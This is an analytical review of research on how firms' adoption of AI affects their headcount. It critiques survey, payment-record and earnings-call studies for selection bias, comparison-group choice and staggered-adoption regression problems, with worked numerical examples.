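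Averages are also less accurate when respondents choose from bands. Yotzov and colleagues count every fall of more than 5 percent as 7.5 percent, so a firm that used AI to halve its workforce counts the same as one that cut 6 percent. If one in a hundred equally sized firms halved its workforce, the true average would fall by 0.5 percentage points, but the published average would fall by less than 0.1.

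## Depth, breadth and purpose of AI use

A yes-or-no measure of AI adoption groups an accountancy practice where one partner drafts letters with a chatbot with an insurer that has rebuilt its claims department around AI. If adoption affects headcount differently at the two kinds of firm, comparing adopters with non-adopters gives an average of the two effects that depends on how many firms of each kind are in the sample.

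Suppose AI adds 10 percent to headcount at intensive users and nothing at light users, which is roughly the difference Kharazian and colleagues found between the highest and lowest spenders. If one adopter in ten is an intensive user, the average effect among adopters is 1 percent, too small for most studies to distinguish from zero. If half are intensive users, as might happen in a sample of software companies, the average is 5 percent. The two samples would give conflicting results even though AI had the same effect on each kind of firm.

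Depth is how much a firm spends on AI or how far it has built AI into its operations. Breadth is how many of its functions, tasks or workers use AI. Purpose is what the firm wants from AI, such as lower labour costs or new products. A firm can use AI deeply without using it broadly. For example, two firms with 100 workers might each send 10,000 chatbot messages a week. In the first, ten programmers send 1,000 each, while in the second, every worker sends 100. Both average 100 messages per employee, but the second firm has ten times as many users.

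*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI study, measures depth and breadth of use at US public companies that buy ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of the chatbot for organisations. It measures depth by messages and generated text per employee, and breadth by weekly users per employee. Across all organisations that bought the product between January 2024 and June 2025, the amount of text it generated nearly quadrupled from June 2025 to March 2026. A yes-or-no measure of adoption would record no change over that period, because they had all already adopted it.

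### Functions, operations and workers' tasks

The AI supplement that the Census Bureau added to its business survey in November 2025 asked how firms use AI, as well as whether they do. For this survey, the bureau splits a sample of about 1.2 million US businesses into six panels and asks each panel to respond every 12 weeks for a year. According to the U.S. Census Bureau, the supplement covered 15 business functions, including finance, human resources, customer service and research. It also asked what firms had changed to use AI, such as training staff, adjusting workflows or investing in new technology. Bonney and colleagues call these changes operational investment. Other questions covered the tasks for which workers use generative AI.

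Of the firms that use AI, 57 percent use it in three or fewer functions. The most common are sales and marketing (52 percent), strategy and business development (45 percent) and IT (41 percent). Firms use it least in production, distribution and sourcing. Workers mainly use it to write or edit (85 percent), find information or technical help (50 percent) and analyse documents (47 percent), and 65 percent of firms limit it to three or fewer tasks.

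Bonney and colleagues then ran regressions to estimate how outcomes varied with each measure of AI use while holding the other measures constant. Firms performed better commercially if they used AI in more functions, used it in more of their workers' tasks or invested more in changing their operations to support it. Firms that used AI in more functions or invested more in these changes were also more likely to report that AI had reduced their employment, but workers' use of AI in their tasks had no significant link with these reported reductions.

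One explanation is that headcount changes when a manager reorganises a department, not when staff start using a chatbot. An employee who saves half an hour on a report will probably spend it on something else unless somebody redistributes the work. But holding the other measures constant can also hide an effect. If a firm deploys AI in customer service because staff there were already using it, the regression will attribute any later job cuts to the deployment and none to the staff's earlier use.

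In the same survey, 66 percent of the firms that use AI use it only to augment tasks, which means helping workers to do them, and only 2 percent of firms report that AI reduced employment. These figures are compatible with the results above because an outcome can be much more common in one group than another and still be rare in both. Suppose 1,000 firms use AI, 570 of them in three or fewer functions and 430 in more. If 6 of the narrow users and 14 of the broad users cut jobs because of AI, only 2 percent of the 1,000 firms have cut jobs, but broad users are about three times as likely to have done so (3.3 percent against 1.1 percent).

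Augmentation can also lead to job cuts. If ten clerks with AI can do the work of twelve, the firm may leave two posts empty even though no task has passed entirely to software. But a firm can also hand tasks to AI and keep everyone. Bonney and colleagues report that 71 percent of firms that replaced tasks replaced only a small number.

The regressions on job cuts also don't show that broad use lowers employment on average. A firm with AI in ten functions has more places where AI could change staffing in either direction, so broad use could go with both more cuts and more additions. That would fit with the better commercial performance of broad users and with the bureau's later answers, in which slightly more firms reported an AI-related increase in employment than a decrease.

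Firm size could produce some of the link between breadth of AI use and job cuts. A five-person shop has no human resources department in which to use AI, and it has few jobs to cut. If AI had a one-in-a-thousand chance of eliminating any given job, 0.5 percent of five-person firms would report a cut, compared with 63 percent of firms with 1,000 workers. Controlling for size removes this effect only if it compares firms of very similar size. Who fills in the survey also matters, because a respondent who knows about AI use in ten departments is more likely to know that one of them left a post unfilled because of AI.

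### Intensive use and hiring in the euro area

A survey by the European Central Bank gives the opposite sign. The bank asks firms about their access to finance each quarter, and in late 2025 it also asked how much they used AI. It counts firms as intensive users if they answered "significant use" rather than infrequent or moderate use. The survey sets no threshold for spending or hours, so a small design studio where everyone uses an image generator might reasonably choose "significant", while a large bank with dozens of AI systems might choose "moderate". *What separates firms that use AI intensively from firms that don't?* (Chaloupka, Lalinský and Lopez-Garcia, 2026) reports that more than 70 percent of euro area firms used AI but only 7 percent used it intensively. Infrequent and moderate users therefore outnumber intensive users by about nine to one among the survey's AI users.

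Lebastard and Sondermann (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used answers from about 5,300 of these firms and found no significant difference in hiring between firms that use AI and firms that don't. However, intensive users were about 4 percentage points more likely to take on additional staff, and firms that invested in AI were nearly 2 percentage points more likely. For example, if 20 percent of otherwise similar firms expanded in a given quarter, about 24 percent of intensive users would have. Small firms account for the result, and large firms showed no effect.

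The outcome measures whether a firm's workforce grew or shrank, but not by how much. Suppose that of 100 intensive users, 24 hire one person each and 4 cut ten each, while of 100 other firms, 20 hire one person each and 5 cut two each. The intensive users are more likely to grow and less likely to shrink, but together they lose 16 workers while the other firms gain 10. Lebastard and Sondermann used an ordered probit, a model that places firms on a single scale from falling to rising employment. In this model, any characteristic that makes growth more likely also makes shrinkage less likely, so it can't show that intensive use leads some firms to expand and others to cut.

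Lebastard and Sondermann compared firms of similar size, age, sector and country with similar changes in turnover, profits, investment and outlook. If AI brings a firm new customers and it hires people to serve them, the estimate leaves out much of that hiring, because turnover also rose at the comparison firms. The estimate should therefore mostly reflect the labour-saving side of AI, which makes a positive result surprising. Lebastard and Sondermann suggest that firms hire people to develop and run AI while maintaining their existing production. Intensive users may also be hiring ahead of growth that has yet to reach their turnover.

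The result also varies with why firms use AI. Firms that use it for research, development and innovation account for the extra hiring. Firms that use it to cut labour costs hire less and lay off more, but only 15 percent of AI-using firms gave labour costs as a reason. The overall association is positive partly because so few firms use AI for this purpose, and with a different mix of motives the same survey could have shown a negative one.

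The American and European results conflict less than they seem to, because Census respondents reported only the employment changes they attributed to AI, while European respondents reported changes for any reason. A firm that replaced three clerks with AI and hired five salespeople for a new shop would count as an AI-related decrease in the Census survey and as an expansion in the European one. The Census survey also measures AI use by counting the functions in which a firm uses it, while the European survey relies on the firm's own judgement of how heavily it uses AI.

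### Purpose in French firms

French data allow a closer look at purpose, though for older technology. Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, combined official surveys of firms' technology use in 2017 and 2020 with payroll and company accounts. They took firms that had not adopted AI by 2017 and compared the 232 that did so by 2020 with the 636 that did not. Their method is an event study, a form of difference-in-differences that estimates a separate gap for each year:

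ln Y = δ(year) × Adopt + firm effect + industry-by-year effect + error

Y is a firm's employment or sales, and Adopt equals one for the 232 adopters. The firm effect removes permanent differences between firms, such as size, and the industry-by-year effect removes anything that affected a whole industry in a given year. Each δ measures the gap between adopters and non-adopters in the same industry that year, relative to the gap in 2017. The values for 2014 to 2016 are a check for pre-trends.

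Employment and sales were both about 5 percent (0.05 log points) higher after adoption. Aghion and colleagues interpret this as productivity gains that let firms grow enough to outweigh any jobs AI displaced. But because employment and sales rose by the same proportion, sales per worker hardly changed. This would happen if AI made workers more productive and firms passed the whole gain on in lower prices, but also if AI did nothing and adopters were winning more business for other reasons. Adopters did differ from non-adopters, with 108 employees on average against 35, and engineers made up 18 percent of their staff against 6 percent.

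Aghion and colleagues also sorted occupations by how much of the work AI could do and how easily it could do that work without a person. Employment rose in occupations with high exposure and little need for human supervision, where they had expected AI to reduce it. It rose slightly in exposed occupations where AI is more likely to assist workers, such as architects, and didn't change in occupations with little exposure, such as cooks and roofers. In the online appendix, they show that each group's share of the firm's employment stayed about the same.

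That last result weakens the causal interpretation. Under the accounting identity, groups inside one firm can differ only in task shares and output per worker, and in France those differences were close to zero. Nearly all of the measured effect is therefore extra volume, which a good sales year unrelated to AI would also raise.

The average also combines uses of AI associated with employment growth and uses associated with decline. In the most replaceable occupations, employment rose at firms that used AI in production processes or IT security and fell slightly at firms that used it for administration. In occupations that AI tends to assist, employment rose at firms that used AI in production or human resources and didn't change at firms that used it in logistics. In the occupations least exposed to AI, employment rose at firms that used it in production and fell at firms that used it in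 marketing and sales.

The pattern for administration makes sense, because firms often buy administrative software to save clerical time. But seven uses and three occupation groups give 21 estimates, and about one of them would be significant at the 5 percent level by chance even if AI had no effect. The number of adopters per use is also small, because there are only 232 adopters across the seven uses, and administration was one of the less common ones. The data don't show which year between 2017 and 2020 a firm started using AI, and the later years include the pandemic, when firms that had invested in IT security may have found it easier to keep operating remotely.

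Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that something other than AI could have raised demand at the firms that adopted it. They defend their method by citing their earlier work on automation equipment, where it gave results similar to those from an instrument (a variable that shifts adoption without otherwise affecting employment). This is reassuring, but that equipment was modern manufacturing capital, and firms that buy AI may differ from firms that buy machinery.

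Evidence from the US suggests that using AI for the same purpose can either raise or lower employment. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), a Census Bureau working paper, followed manufacturers between 2017 and 2021. Those that used AI in core production shed labour, bought more robots and became less productive in the short run, but saw gains later. In France, production was the use most consistently associated with employment growth. If disruption comes before growth, whether a study finds job losses or job growth may depend on how long after adoption it measures employment. The French category covers production in service firms as well as factories.

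### Freelancers don't count as headcount

A firm can also cut the labour it pays for without changing its headcount. Writers, designers and programmers hired through online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr aren't on the firm's payroll, so if AI replaces their work, employment at the firm looks the same. It could even rise if existing departments take the work back and need one more person to manage it.

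In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) looked for this substitution in payments made through Ramp, Stevens's employer. The sample is firms that paid freelance marketplaces in the first half of 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Between the end of 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces' share of these firms' spending fell from 0.66 to 0.14 percent, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 percent. More than half of the firms that paid for freelancers in the second quarter of 2022 paid for none three years later.

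To link the two changes, Stevens grouped firms by the share of their spending that went to marketplaces before ChatGPT, reasoning that those most reliant on freelancers had the most to gain from AI. By the third quarter of 2025, the most reliant group had cut its marketplace share by 15 percentage points more than the least reliant group and had raised its AI share by 0.8 points more. Stevens estimates that the most reliant firms spent an extra 3 cents on AI for each dollar they stopped spending on freelancers, while firms in the next group spent an extra 30 cents.

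These ratios assume that AI caused the whole fall in freelance spending, which is doubtful. Stevens chose the most reliant firms for their high marketplace share in a single quarter. Some must have been in the middle of a one-off project, such as a new website, and their share would have dropped afterwards anyway. The paper reports that the same firms had spent significantly more on marketplaces in late 2021, so their share was already falling before ChatGPT. A share also falls when a firm starts paying its other bills through Ramp, even if its freelancers earn as much as before.

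Replacing freelancers can also account for only a small part of what these firms spend on AI. Their spending on freelance marketplaces fell by an amount equal to 0.52 percent of total spending. If 3 to 30 cents of AI replaced each dollar of freelance work, that would have taken between 0.02 and 0.16 percent of total spending, while firms spent 2.85 percent on AI. Payment records can't show whether the rest went to helping employees, replacing them or building products.

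If AI replaces freelancers, studies that find no effect on headcount miss those losses. They probably miss the most at small firms in media, marketing and software, which are also among the most likely to use AI.

### Firms choose how deeply to use AI

Firms choose how much AI to use, and those that use it heavily might have grown more anyway. Employment growth at heavy users and none at light users is therefore not good evidence that AI causes growth. By contrast, a larger effect at a higher dose in a drug trial is evidence that the drug works, because researchers assign the dose.

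| | Non-users | Light users | Intensive users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth without AI | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| True effect of AI | none | none | −3 points |
| Growth the researcher observes | 2% | 2% | 7% |
| Estimated effect | | 0 | +5 points |

In this invented example, AI reduces employment at the firms that use it most, but a researcher who treats the gap in employment growth between firms as the effect of AI would wrongly conclude that it increases employment. The estimates also rise steadily with depth of use, which makes the mistake more convincing.

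Selection is probably stronger for depth of use than for adoption. Nearly any firm can buy a few chatbot subscriptions, but building AI into core operations takes money and planning. Chaloupka and colleagues found that 84 percent of intensive users in the euro area had invested in AI, compared with 33 percent of moderate users. Intensive users were also more likely to combine several sources of finance, and more likely to be small firms, young firms or technology businesses. They cited employment growth, research and new products as reasons for using AI more often than other users did. If a firm buys AI because it intends to hire, its later hiring is not an effect of the AI.

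Competition can have the same effect. When the share of similar firms investing in AI was 10 percentage points higher, a firm was about 1.9 points more likely to use AI intensively. The link was strongest in information technology and professional services, where fast-growing firms are common. In the same survey, Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues (2026) found that firms using AI were already more likely than others to expect higher turnover and more investment in fixed assets.

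Growth can also directly increase a firm's depth of AI use when depth is measured by spending. Many vendors charge per user, so a firm that hires 20 people will often buy 20 more licences, which raises its AI spending. Measuring spending per employee solves this problem but not the others.

Selection can also produce a negative gradient. A company might retrain staff, put AI into several departments and cut jobs, all under a single plan to reduce costs. The Census data would show broad use, high operational investment and an AI-related fall in employment, even if the company would have cut the same jobs without AI. This problem is worse for purpose than for depth, because a firm that says it uses AI to reduce labour costs has already stated its intentions for employment.

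Lebastard and Sondermann compared firms with similar turnover and outlook, which removes part of the difference between expanding and stagnant companies. But they had only one observation per firm, so they couldn't check whether employment at the intensive users was already changing before they adopted AI. That would take several years of data.

Randomly assigning AI to firms would not by itself show how depth of use affects employment. Suppose a vendor gave free licences to 500 firms chosen by lottery. Comparing them with the firms that lost the lottery would give a fair estimate of the average effect of being offered AI. But comparing winners that used it heavily with winners that barely used it would reintroduce selection bias, because the firms would have chosen how much to use. The vendor would also have to randomise the amount of AI it offered, for instance by giving some winners ten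 licences and others two hundred.

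## Comparing adopters with firms that have not adopted

US Census records go back far enough to show how firms that now use AI were growing before they could buy it. *Advanced Technology Adoption* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) uses a 2019 survey that asked US firms whether they had used AI, robots, specialised software, cloud computing or dedicated equipment between 2016 and 2018. Only 3.2 percent of firms used AI and 2 percent used robots. Large firms were more likely to use either technology. Among the largest 1 percent of firms in each industry, 5.5 percent used AI, compared with 3.1 percent of firms between the 50th and 75th percentiles by size.

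The researchers then listed the workplaces that belonged to each firm in 2018 and followed their employment through the Census Bureau's business records from 1978 onwards. They estimated this equation separately for each technology:

employment = cohort effect + industry-by-year effect + γ(cohort) × Adopter + δ(year) × Adopter + error

Each observation is one workplace in one year, and a cohort is a group of workplaces that opened at around the same time. Adopter equals one if the firm that owned the workplace in 2018 used the technology. The γ terms allow adopters' workplaces to start out larger or smaller than others, and the δ terms show how the gap between adopters and other firms in the same industry changed over the years. (Employment enters as an inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves like a logarithm but allows zeros.)

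Workplaces that opened between 1977 and 1984 and belonged to robot-using firms in 2018 started out 24.3 percent larger than others. From the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, robot users' workplaces added 11.1 percent more employment than other workplaces did, but robots didn't spread quickly in the US until the late 1990s. Robot users' growth advantage fell from 0.8 percent a year between 1978 and 1998 to 0.4 percent a year after that. AI adoption was concentrated in 2016 to 2018, but the adopters' workplaces had also been larger and faster-growing than others for decades.

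Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that adopters are large because large, growing firms are more likely to adopt, and that automation technologies have had small or negative effects on their employment. The evidence for selection is stronger than the evidence on effects. The survey doesn't give adoption dates, and a growth advantage might halve just because firms slow down as they mature. For AI, the records stop about three years after adoption took off. A workplace may also have had a different owner in the 1980s, so a company that bought thriving factories would seem to have always grown quickly.

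### How selection creates a gap

Let A₁ be the employment growth of adopters with AI, A₀ the growth they would have had without it, and N the growth of non-adopters. A researcher observes A₁ and N. The gap between them splits into two parts:

A₁ − N = (A₁ − A₀) + (A₀ − N)

measured gap = effect of AI + difference in growth without AI

Difference-in-differences does not remove the difference in growth, because it cancels gaps in size, not gaps in growth rates.

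In the Ramp payment data that Kharazian and colleagues used, the median adopter grew by 6.0 percent in the year before it adopted AI, while the median firm that never adopted grew by 1.6 percent. If AI had no effect and both groups kept growing at these rates, after two years adopters would have grown by a factor of 1.06² = 1.124 and the others by 1.016² = 1.032. Adopters would then be about 9 percent ahead (1.124 / 1.032 = 1.089). AI would have to reduce adopters' employment by about 8 percent for the two groups to show the same growth.

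Among the firms that went on to spend the most on AI per employee, median growth before adoption was 8.9 percent a year, and the same calculation gives a gap of 15 percent. These figures are rough because adopters' growth is from the year before each adopted, while never-adopters' growth is from 2024, when hiring was slower than in 2022. Some of the difference may therefore reflect timing.

### Payments to AI vendors at 21,559 firms

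Kharazian and colleagues linked Ramp's records of payments to AI vendors with monthly headcounts from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company that builds employment histories from public online profiles. The data run from January 2021 to February 2026. A firm counts as an adopter from the start of its first three consecutive months of spending at least $100 a month on AI, and remains one even if it later cancels. The rule excludes one-off purchases, but the threshold is low, since five chatbot subscriptions at $20 each would meet it.

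The researchers divided adopters by spending per employee:

intensity = AI spending in the first three months / (3 × headcount in the month before adoption)

The top third, 1,664 heavy spenders, paid an average of $33.67 per employee a month. The other 3,969 adopters, the light spenders, paid $2.78. The remaining 15,926 firms never adopted. The researchers tried other measures, such as total spending and the number of vendors, and chose this one partly because it was closely related to buying coding agents and direct access to AI models for a firm's own software. Spending in the first three months also predicted spending two years later.

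The researchers compared adopters with two sets of firms. Compared with firms that never adopted, both heavy and light spenders seemed to gain workers. But adopters' employment was already growing faster in the year before adoption. Using the month just before adoption as the baseline, the researchers tested whether the gap was statistically different from zero in each of the 11 months from twelve months to two months before adoption. For light spenders, it was in all 11.

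The researchers therefore preferred to compare adopters with firms that had not adopted AI by the month in question but would do so later. A firm that buys AI in 2025 probably resembles one that bought it in 2023 more than it resembles one that never buys it. They also compared heavy spenders with future heavy spenders and light spenders with future light spenders, and adjusted for sector.

| Comparison group | Light spenders | Heavy spenders |
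|---|---|---|
| Never-adopters | +6.5% (11 of 11 earlier months differ) | +12.6% (8 of 11 differ) |
| Not-yet-adopters | −0.6% (0 of 11 differ) | +10.2% (3 of 11 differ) |

Light spenders make up 70 percent of the adopters in the sample. For them, changing only the comparison group turned a significant gain in headcount into an effect indistinguishable from zero. Two research teams with these data could have published different conclusions about the typical adopter.

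### Why existing users make poor comparison firms

Firms in the Ramp sample adopted AI in different months, which creates a problem for the regression economists long used by default. That regression gives each firm and each period its own fixed effect and estimates a single number, β, for the effect of using AI. An example with two firms shows how it can go wrong. AI adds 10 workers in the period when a firm adopts it and another 30 in the next period, and nothing else affects employment.

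| Firm | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (adopts in period 2) | 100 | 110 | 140 |
| Late (adopts in period 3) | 100 | 100 | 110 |

Here the regression's β is exactly the average of two comparisons. Between periods 1 and 2, Early grows by 10 and Late does not grow, which gives +10. Between periods 2 and 3, Late adopts and grows by 10 while Early grows by 30, which gives 10 − 30 = −20. The regression therefore shows a loss of 5 workers, although AI raised employment at both firms, by an average of 20 workers across the three firm-periods with AI.

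The error comes from using Early as the comparison firm in period 3, when AI is still adding to its workforce. If AI added 10 workers once and nothing afterwards, Early's employment would be flat in period 3 and the regression would correctly estimate the effect as +10. The error arises when the effect builds up over time, as most theories of AI adoption suggest it would. If AI gradually reduced employment, the same regression could show a gain.

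Kharazian and colleagues avoided this with a method that the econometricians Callaway and Sant'Anna published in 2021. It produces a separate estimate for each group of firms that adopted in the same month, g, and for each later month, t:

effect(g, t) = change from month g − 1 to month t at firms that adopted in month g, minus the same change at firms that had not adopted by month t

The researcher then averages these estimates. A firm that already uses AI never serves as a comparison. In the example, the effect on Early in period 2 is 10 − 0 = 10. In period 3 every firm uses AI, so the method gives no estimate. If another firm stayed at 100 workers and adopted in period 4, the method would give the true effects, which are 10 and 40 for Early and 10 for Late.

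The method therefore needs firms that have not yet adopted, and eventually none are left. The Ramp data end in February 2026, and the researchers needed three months of spending to classify a firm, so the last adopters they could classify started in December 2025. That makes November 2025 the last month with comparison firms that had not yet adopted. Any estimate of the effect 24 months after adoption must come from firms that adopted by November 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release.

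### Ten percent on average, 57 percent by month 24

When the comparison group is firms that have not yet adopted AI, the estimate for heavy spenders is 0.097 log points, or 10.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 15 percent. Their entry-level headcount rose by 12.0 percent, and entry-level workers' share of the workforce rose by 1.15 percentage points. Sales staff increased by 10.3 percent, engineers by 7.3 percent and customer service staff by 6.3 percent. At light spenders, the share of entry-level workers fell by 0.5 percentage points and the share of managers rose by 0.7, although neither group's headcount changed significantly.

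Kharazian (2026) suggests in *We can finally say AI isn't killing jobs* that heavy spenders look for people who know how to use AI and find them among recent graduates. Another explanation is that a fast-growing company fills junior posts before senior ones, whatever software it uses. The 12 percent is also less exact than it looks, because the researchers added one to each entry-level count before taking logarithms. This kept firms with no junior staff in the data, but it shrinks changes at small firms. If a firm goes from one junior to two, its junior staff has doubled, but the change counts as a rise of 50 percent.

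The gains come mostly from one sector, Information, which includes software, internet and media companies. Heavy spenders there grew by an estimated 13.4 percent, with a confidence interval from about 1 to 27 percent. The estimate for professional and technical services was positive but not statistically significant, and the estimates for other sectors were near zero or very imprecise.

The 10.2 percent is the average of the monthly gaps from adoption to month 24, although Kharazian and colleagues describe it as growth over the two years after adoption. The gap was 0.003 log points in the month of adoption, 0.071 after six months, 0.188 after twelve, 0.277 after eighteen and 0.452 after twenty-four. If the comparison is right, the last figure means that heavy spenders were 57 percent larger than they would have been without AI.

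That is hard to believe. The average heavy spender had 27 workers and, at the average spending per employee, paid about $900 a month for AI at the start. If it had kept growing at the 8.9 percent a year typical of this group, it would have had 32 workers after two years. A gap of 0.452 log points raises that to 50, and the 18 extra workers would cost more than $2 million a year at the group's average salary. Firms do spend more on AI over time, and a software company could in principle use it to win that much new business. But when a firm adds half as many workers again in two years, something else has usually happened, such as an investment round or a successful product.

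Kharazian and colleagues interpret the rising estimates as a learning effect, with firms taking six to twelve months to work out how to use the tools. The rise could also reflect a changing mix of firms. The six-month estimate includes firms that adopted as late as spring 2025, while the 24-month estimate includes only those that adopted in the first year after ChatGPT's release. If the earliest adopters were the most ambitious start-ups, the estimates would rise even if no firm's gain from AI grew. The researchers note that the later estimates have wider confidence intervals because fewer firms remain.

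### Start-ups that buy AI when they expand

The heavy spenders are unusual firms, partly because of how the researchers defined them. The $100 threshold is the same for firms of every size, so a firm with 10 workers must spend at least $10 per employee to count as an adopter, while a firm with 200 needs to spend only 50 cents per employee. Small adopters are therefore much more likely to be in the heavy group, where firms average 27 workers, than in the light group, where they average 193. Comparing heavy with light spenders therefore also means comparing small firms with large ones. The estimates weight firms equally, so a hire at a company of ten moves the average a hundred times as much as a hire at a company of a thousand.

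Headcount is also used twice, as the denominator of the spending ratio and as the baseline for growth. Suppose a firm spends $240 a month on AI and has 10 workers, but Revelio counts 8 because two new recruits haven't updated their online profiles. Its monthly spending per employee looks like $30 instead of $24, which could be enough to put it in the heavy group. When the recruits update their profiles, its workforce seems to grow by 25 percent after adoption. Kharazian and colleagues sensibly used headcount from before adoption so that later growth couldn't affect the ratio, but this doesn't remove the error. It probably matters only for the smallest firms, though the sample includes firms with as few as five workers.

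The check on earlier months is also less reassuring for heavy spenders than for light ones. If adopters and not-yet-adopters had been growing at the same rate, about one month in 20 would differ significantly by chance, or roughly half a month out of 11. For heavy spenders, three months did. These failures do not by themselves invalidate the comparison, because a firm's headcount changes slowly and one unusual stretch can make several neighbouring months fail together. But heavy spenders account for the whole headline result, while light spenders, who passed the check in every month, show no effect of AI. A low count of failures can also come from noisy data. The Information firms passed in every month, but their estimate has a standard error more than twice as large as the full sample's, so a gap in earlier growth would have to be larger to be detected.

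Even if adopters and non-adopters had identical employment trends before adoption, something else that affects hiring could happen in the same month as adoption. Suppose two identical start-ups have 25 workers each. Each raises money from investors, signs up for AI tools that month and uses the money to hire 10 people over the following year. One does this in January 2024 and the other in January 2025, and AI has no effect on hiring at either firm. A researcher who compares them during 2024 would still estimate that AI raised employment by 40 percent. Using later adopters as the comparison group doesn't help, because the later adopter hasn't received its investment yet.

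This is plausible for many of the firms in the sample. Venture capital funds back 34 percent of the adopters and 9.5 percent of the never-adopters, and Kharazian writes that a company's funding source is a better predictor of AI adoption than its sector. Ferrando and colleagues report that venture-backed firms in the euro area are also more likely to use AI. Big Technology's *Heavy AI Adoption Linked To More Hiring, Not Layoffs, New Data Shows* points out that many of the hiring firms have investors who need them to grow.

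To test whether adopters grew because of AI or were already expanding, researchers could drop venture-backed firms or match adopters with firms that raised money in the same quarter. They could also repeat the analysis for a product that nobody expects to create jobs, such as a video-calling subscription. If firms grew just as quickly after buying that, the growth after buying AI would seem to reflect expansion that was already under way. An instrument that shifts the date of adoption would be a stronger test.

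### The researchers' reply

Kharazian and colleagues call adoption "highly selected", show that never-adopters are a poor comparison, and publish the count of suspect months beside every estimate. Their main answer to the objection that adopters were growing anyway is that growth speeds up after adoption. Kharazian told the trade publication HCAMag (*Companies spending most on AI are hiring faster than everyone else*, 2026) that among firms growing at similar rates, adopters accelerate relative to those that have yet to adopt.

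That is a good reply to the concern that adopters have always grown faster, and the reason to take the not-yet-adopter estimates more seriously than the others. It doesn't address the concern about investment rounds, because the two start-ups in the example also grew at the same rate until one of them accelerated. The researchers tried controlling for earlier growth but left those controls out because they did little to improve the check on earlier months. The controls wouldn't capture an event in the month of adoption either.

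They also cite the larger gains at firms that spend more as support for their interpretation. But heavy spenders were growing fastest before adoption, so selection would produce the same ranking.

Two of the three researchers work at Ramp, which sells finance software to businesses and which HCAMag describes as an "AI finance platform". The third works at Revelio Labs, which supplied the headcounts. Ramp benefits if businesses believe that spending on AI pays off. There is no sign that this interest affected the estimates, and the working paper contains most of the evidence a critic would need, but the interest may have affected the presentation. Kharazian's newsletter advises young people choosing between similar employers to pick the one that uses AI, because it is "more likely to grow faster". That advice holds up even if AI has no effect on employment, since AI use may be a sign that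 a firm is already growing. The newsletter's title, however, makes a causal claim that the data can't support.

### When the comparison firms lose business to adopters

All of these comparisons also assume that adopters don't affect the firms in the comparison group. In response to the Ramp results, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson wrote that adopters "may grow by gaining market share from non-adopters" (Herrera, 2026, *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up*). Suppose an adopter and a rival each have 100 workers, and the adopter takes enough customers from the rival to move five jobs. The adopter then has 105 workers and the rival has 95. The researcher measures a gap of 10 workers, although the adopter gained only five and the two firms' total employment did not change.

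Job losses at firms competing with adopters probably don't account for much of the 10 percent in the Ramp study. The comparison firms are a few thousand small companies spread across the country, and few are likely to compete directly with any given adopter. Such losses would matter more in a study of one industry or one town. According to Herrera, Kharazian replied that the firms outside the heavy-spending group showed no job gains but no broad losses either.

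### Listed companies, matched by past growth

Another way to deal with selection is to compare adopters with the few never-adopters that resemble them. Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, did this for 13,331 listed companies in more than 90 countries. They identified adopters from earnings calls, the quarterly sessions in which managers present results and answer analysts' questions. A language model classified sentences that mentioned AI by whether the company was already using or investing in it or only talking about it. Its classifications matched the human labels for 87 percent of 500 hand-labelled sentences. A company counts as an adopter once it has reported using or investing in AI in two consecutive quarters.

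In the March 2026 draft of the research, a simple comparison of adopters with other companies showed no effect on employment growth. Rice and Guerrini then matched each adopter with a never-adopter in the same broad sector that had a similar estimated probability of adopting. They based that estimate on size, profit margins, debt, and employment and revenue growth over the previous two years. In their June results, adopters' employment grew about 0.95 percentage points a year more slowly than that of their matches in the three years after adoption. There was no detectable difference before adoption.

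Correcting for selection lowered the estimate here, as it did for the light spenders in the Ramp data. Adoption may therefore have reduced employment, even though the simple comparison gave an estimate of zero.

Matching on past growth has a known weakness, but it would bias the result in the opposite direction from this finding. Most never-adopters grow slowly, so one that matches a fast-growing adopter may have had an unusually good spell and be about to slow down. That would make the adopter look better by comparison, but Rice and Guerrini found that it looked worse. The matched sample also covers only 1,296 of the 2,756 adopters, and probably leaves out many that have no similar non-adopter.

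The results also illustrate the staggered-adoption problem. The matched estimate was −1.43 points a year with the ordinary fixed-effects regression and −0.95, a third smaller, with a method designed for staggered adoption. Some of the difference may arise because the two methods cover different quarters.

Rice and Guerrini's headline finding is that the pattern changed after ChatGPT, but their data are compatible with no change. Employment growth at adopters was 0.34 points lower before the end of 2022 and 0.69 points lower afterwards. Only the second estimate is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two differ. The difference between them is 0.35 points, and its standard error would be about 0.5 if the estimates were independent.

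Matching can't control for plans that nobody outside the company knows about. Rice and Guerrini note that a company may be restructuring when it starts to discuss AI with analysts, and that rising interest rates and the slump in technology hiring hit many adopters after 2022. Leaving out US technology companies reduced the estimate to −0.76 points a year, which was still significant. A manager who intends to cut costs has good reason to mention AI on an earnings call, and a founder with new funding has good reason to buy it. In both cases the hiring plan comes first, and the two studies could find effects with opposite signs because listed companies and start-ups tend to make different plans.

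## Studies that infer adoption from job adverts and résumés

Payment records cover one card company's customers, and earnings calls cover only listed companies. Job adverts and online profiles cover far more firms, so several research teams have tried to infer AI use from them. Some look for firms that advertise for AI specialists, and others count employees whose profiles list AI skills. Other studies estimate AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do whether or not the firm uses it, for example by comparing the text of AI patents with job descriptions.

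Much of this research covers the years before ChatGPT and is best read as evidence about that period. It shows what happened at firms that employed machine-learning engineers, and the results may differ at firms that buy chatbot subscriptions.

### Growth at firms that hired AI specialists

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, started from 180 million US job adverts collected by the data company Burning Glass, now called Lightcast. For each skill in the adverts, they calculated how often adverts asking for it also asked for AI or one of its main branches, such as machine learning. TensorFlow, a software library for building neural networks, scored 0.9, and Microsoft Office scored 0.003. They then searched for 67 high-scoring terms in online profiles from Cognism, another data company. An employee counts as an AI worker if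 one of the terms appears in their job title or description, or in a patent, publication or award from around the time they held the job.

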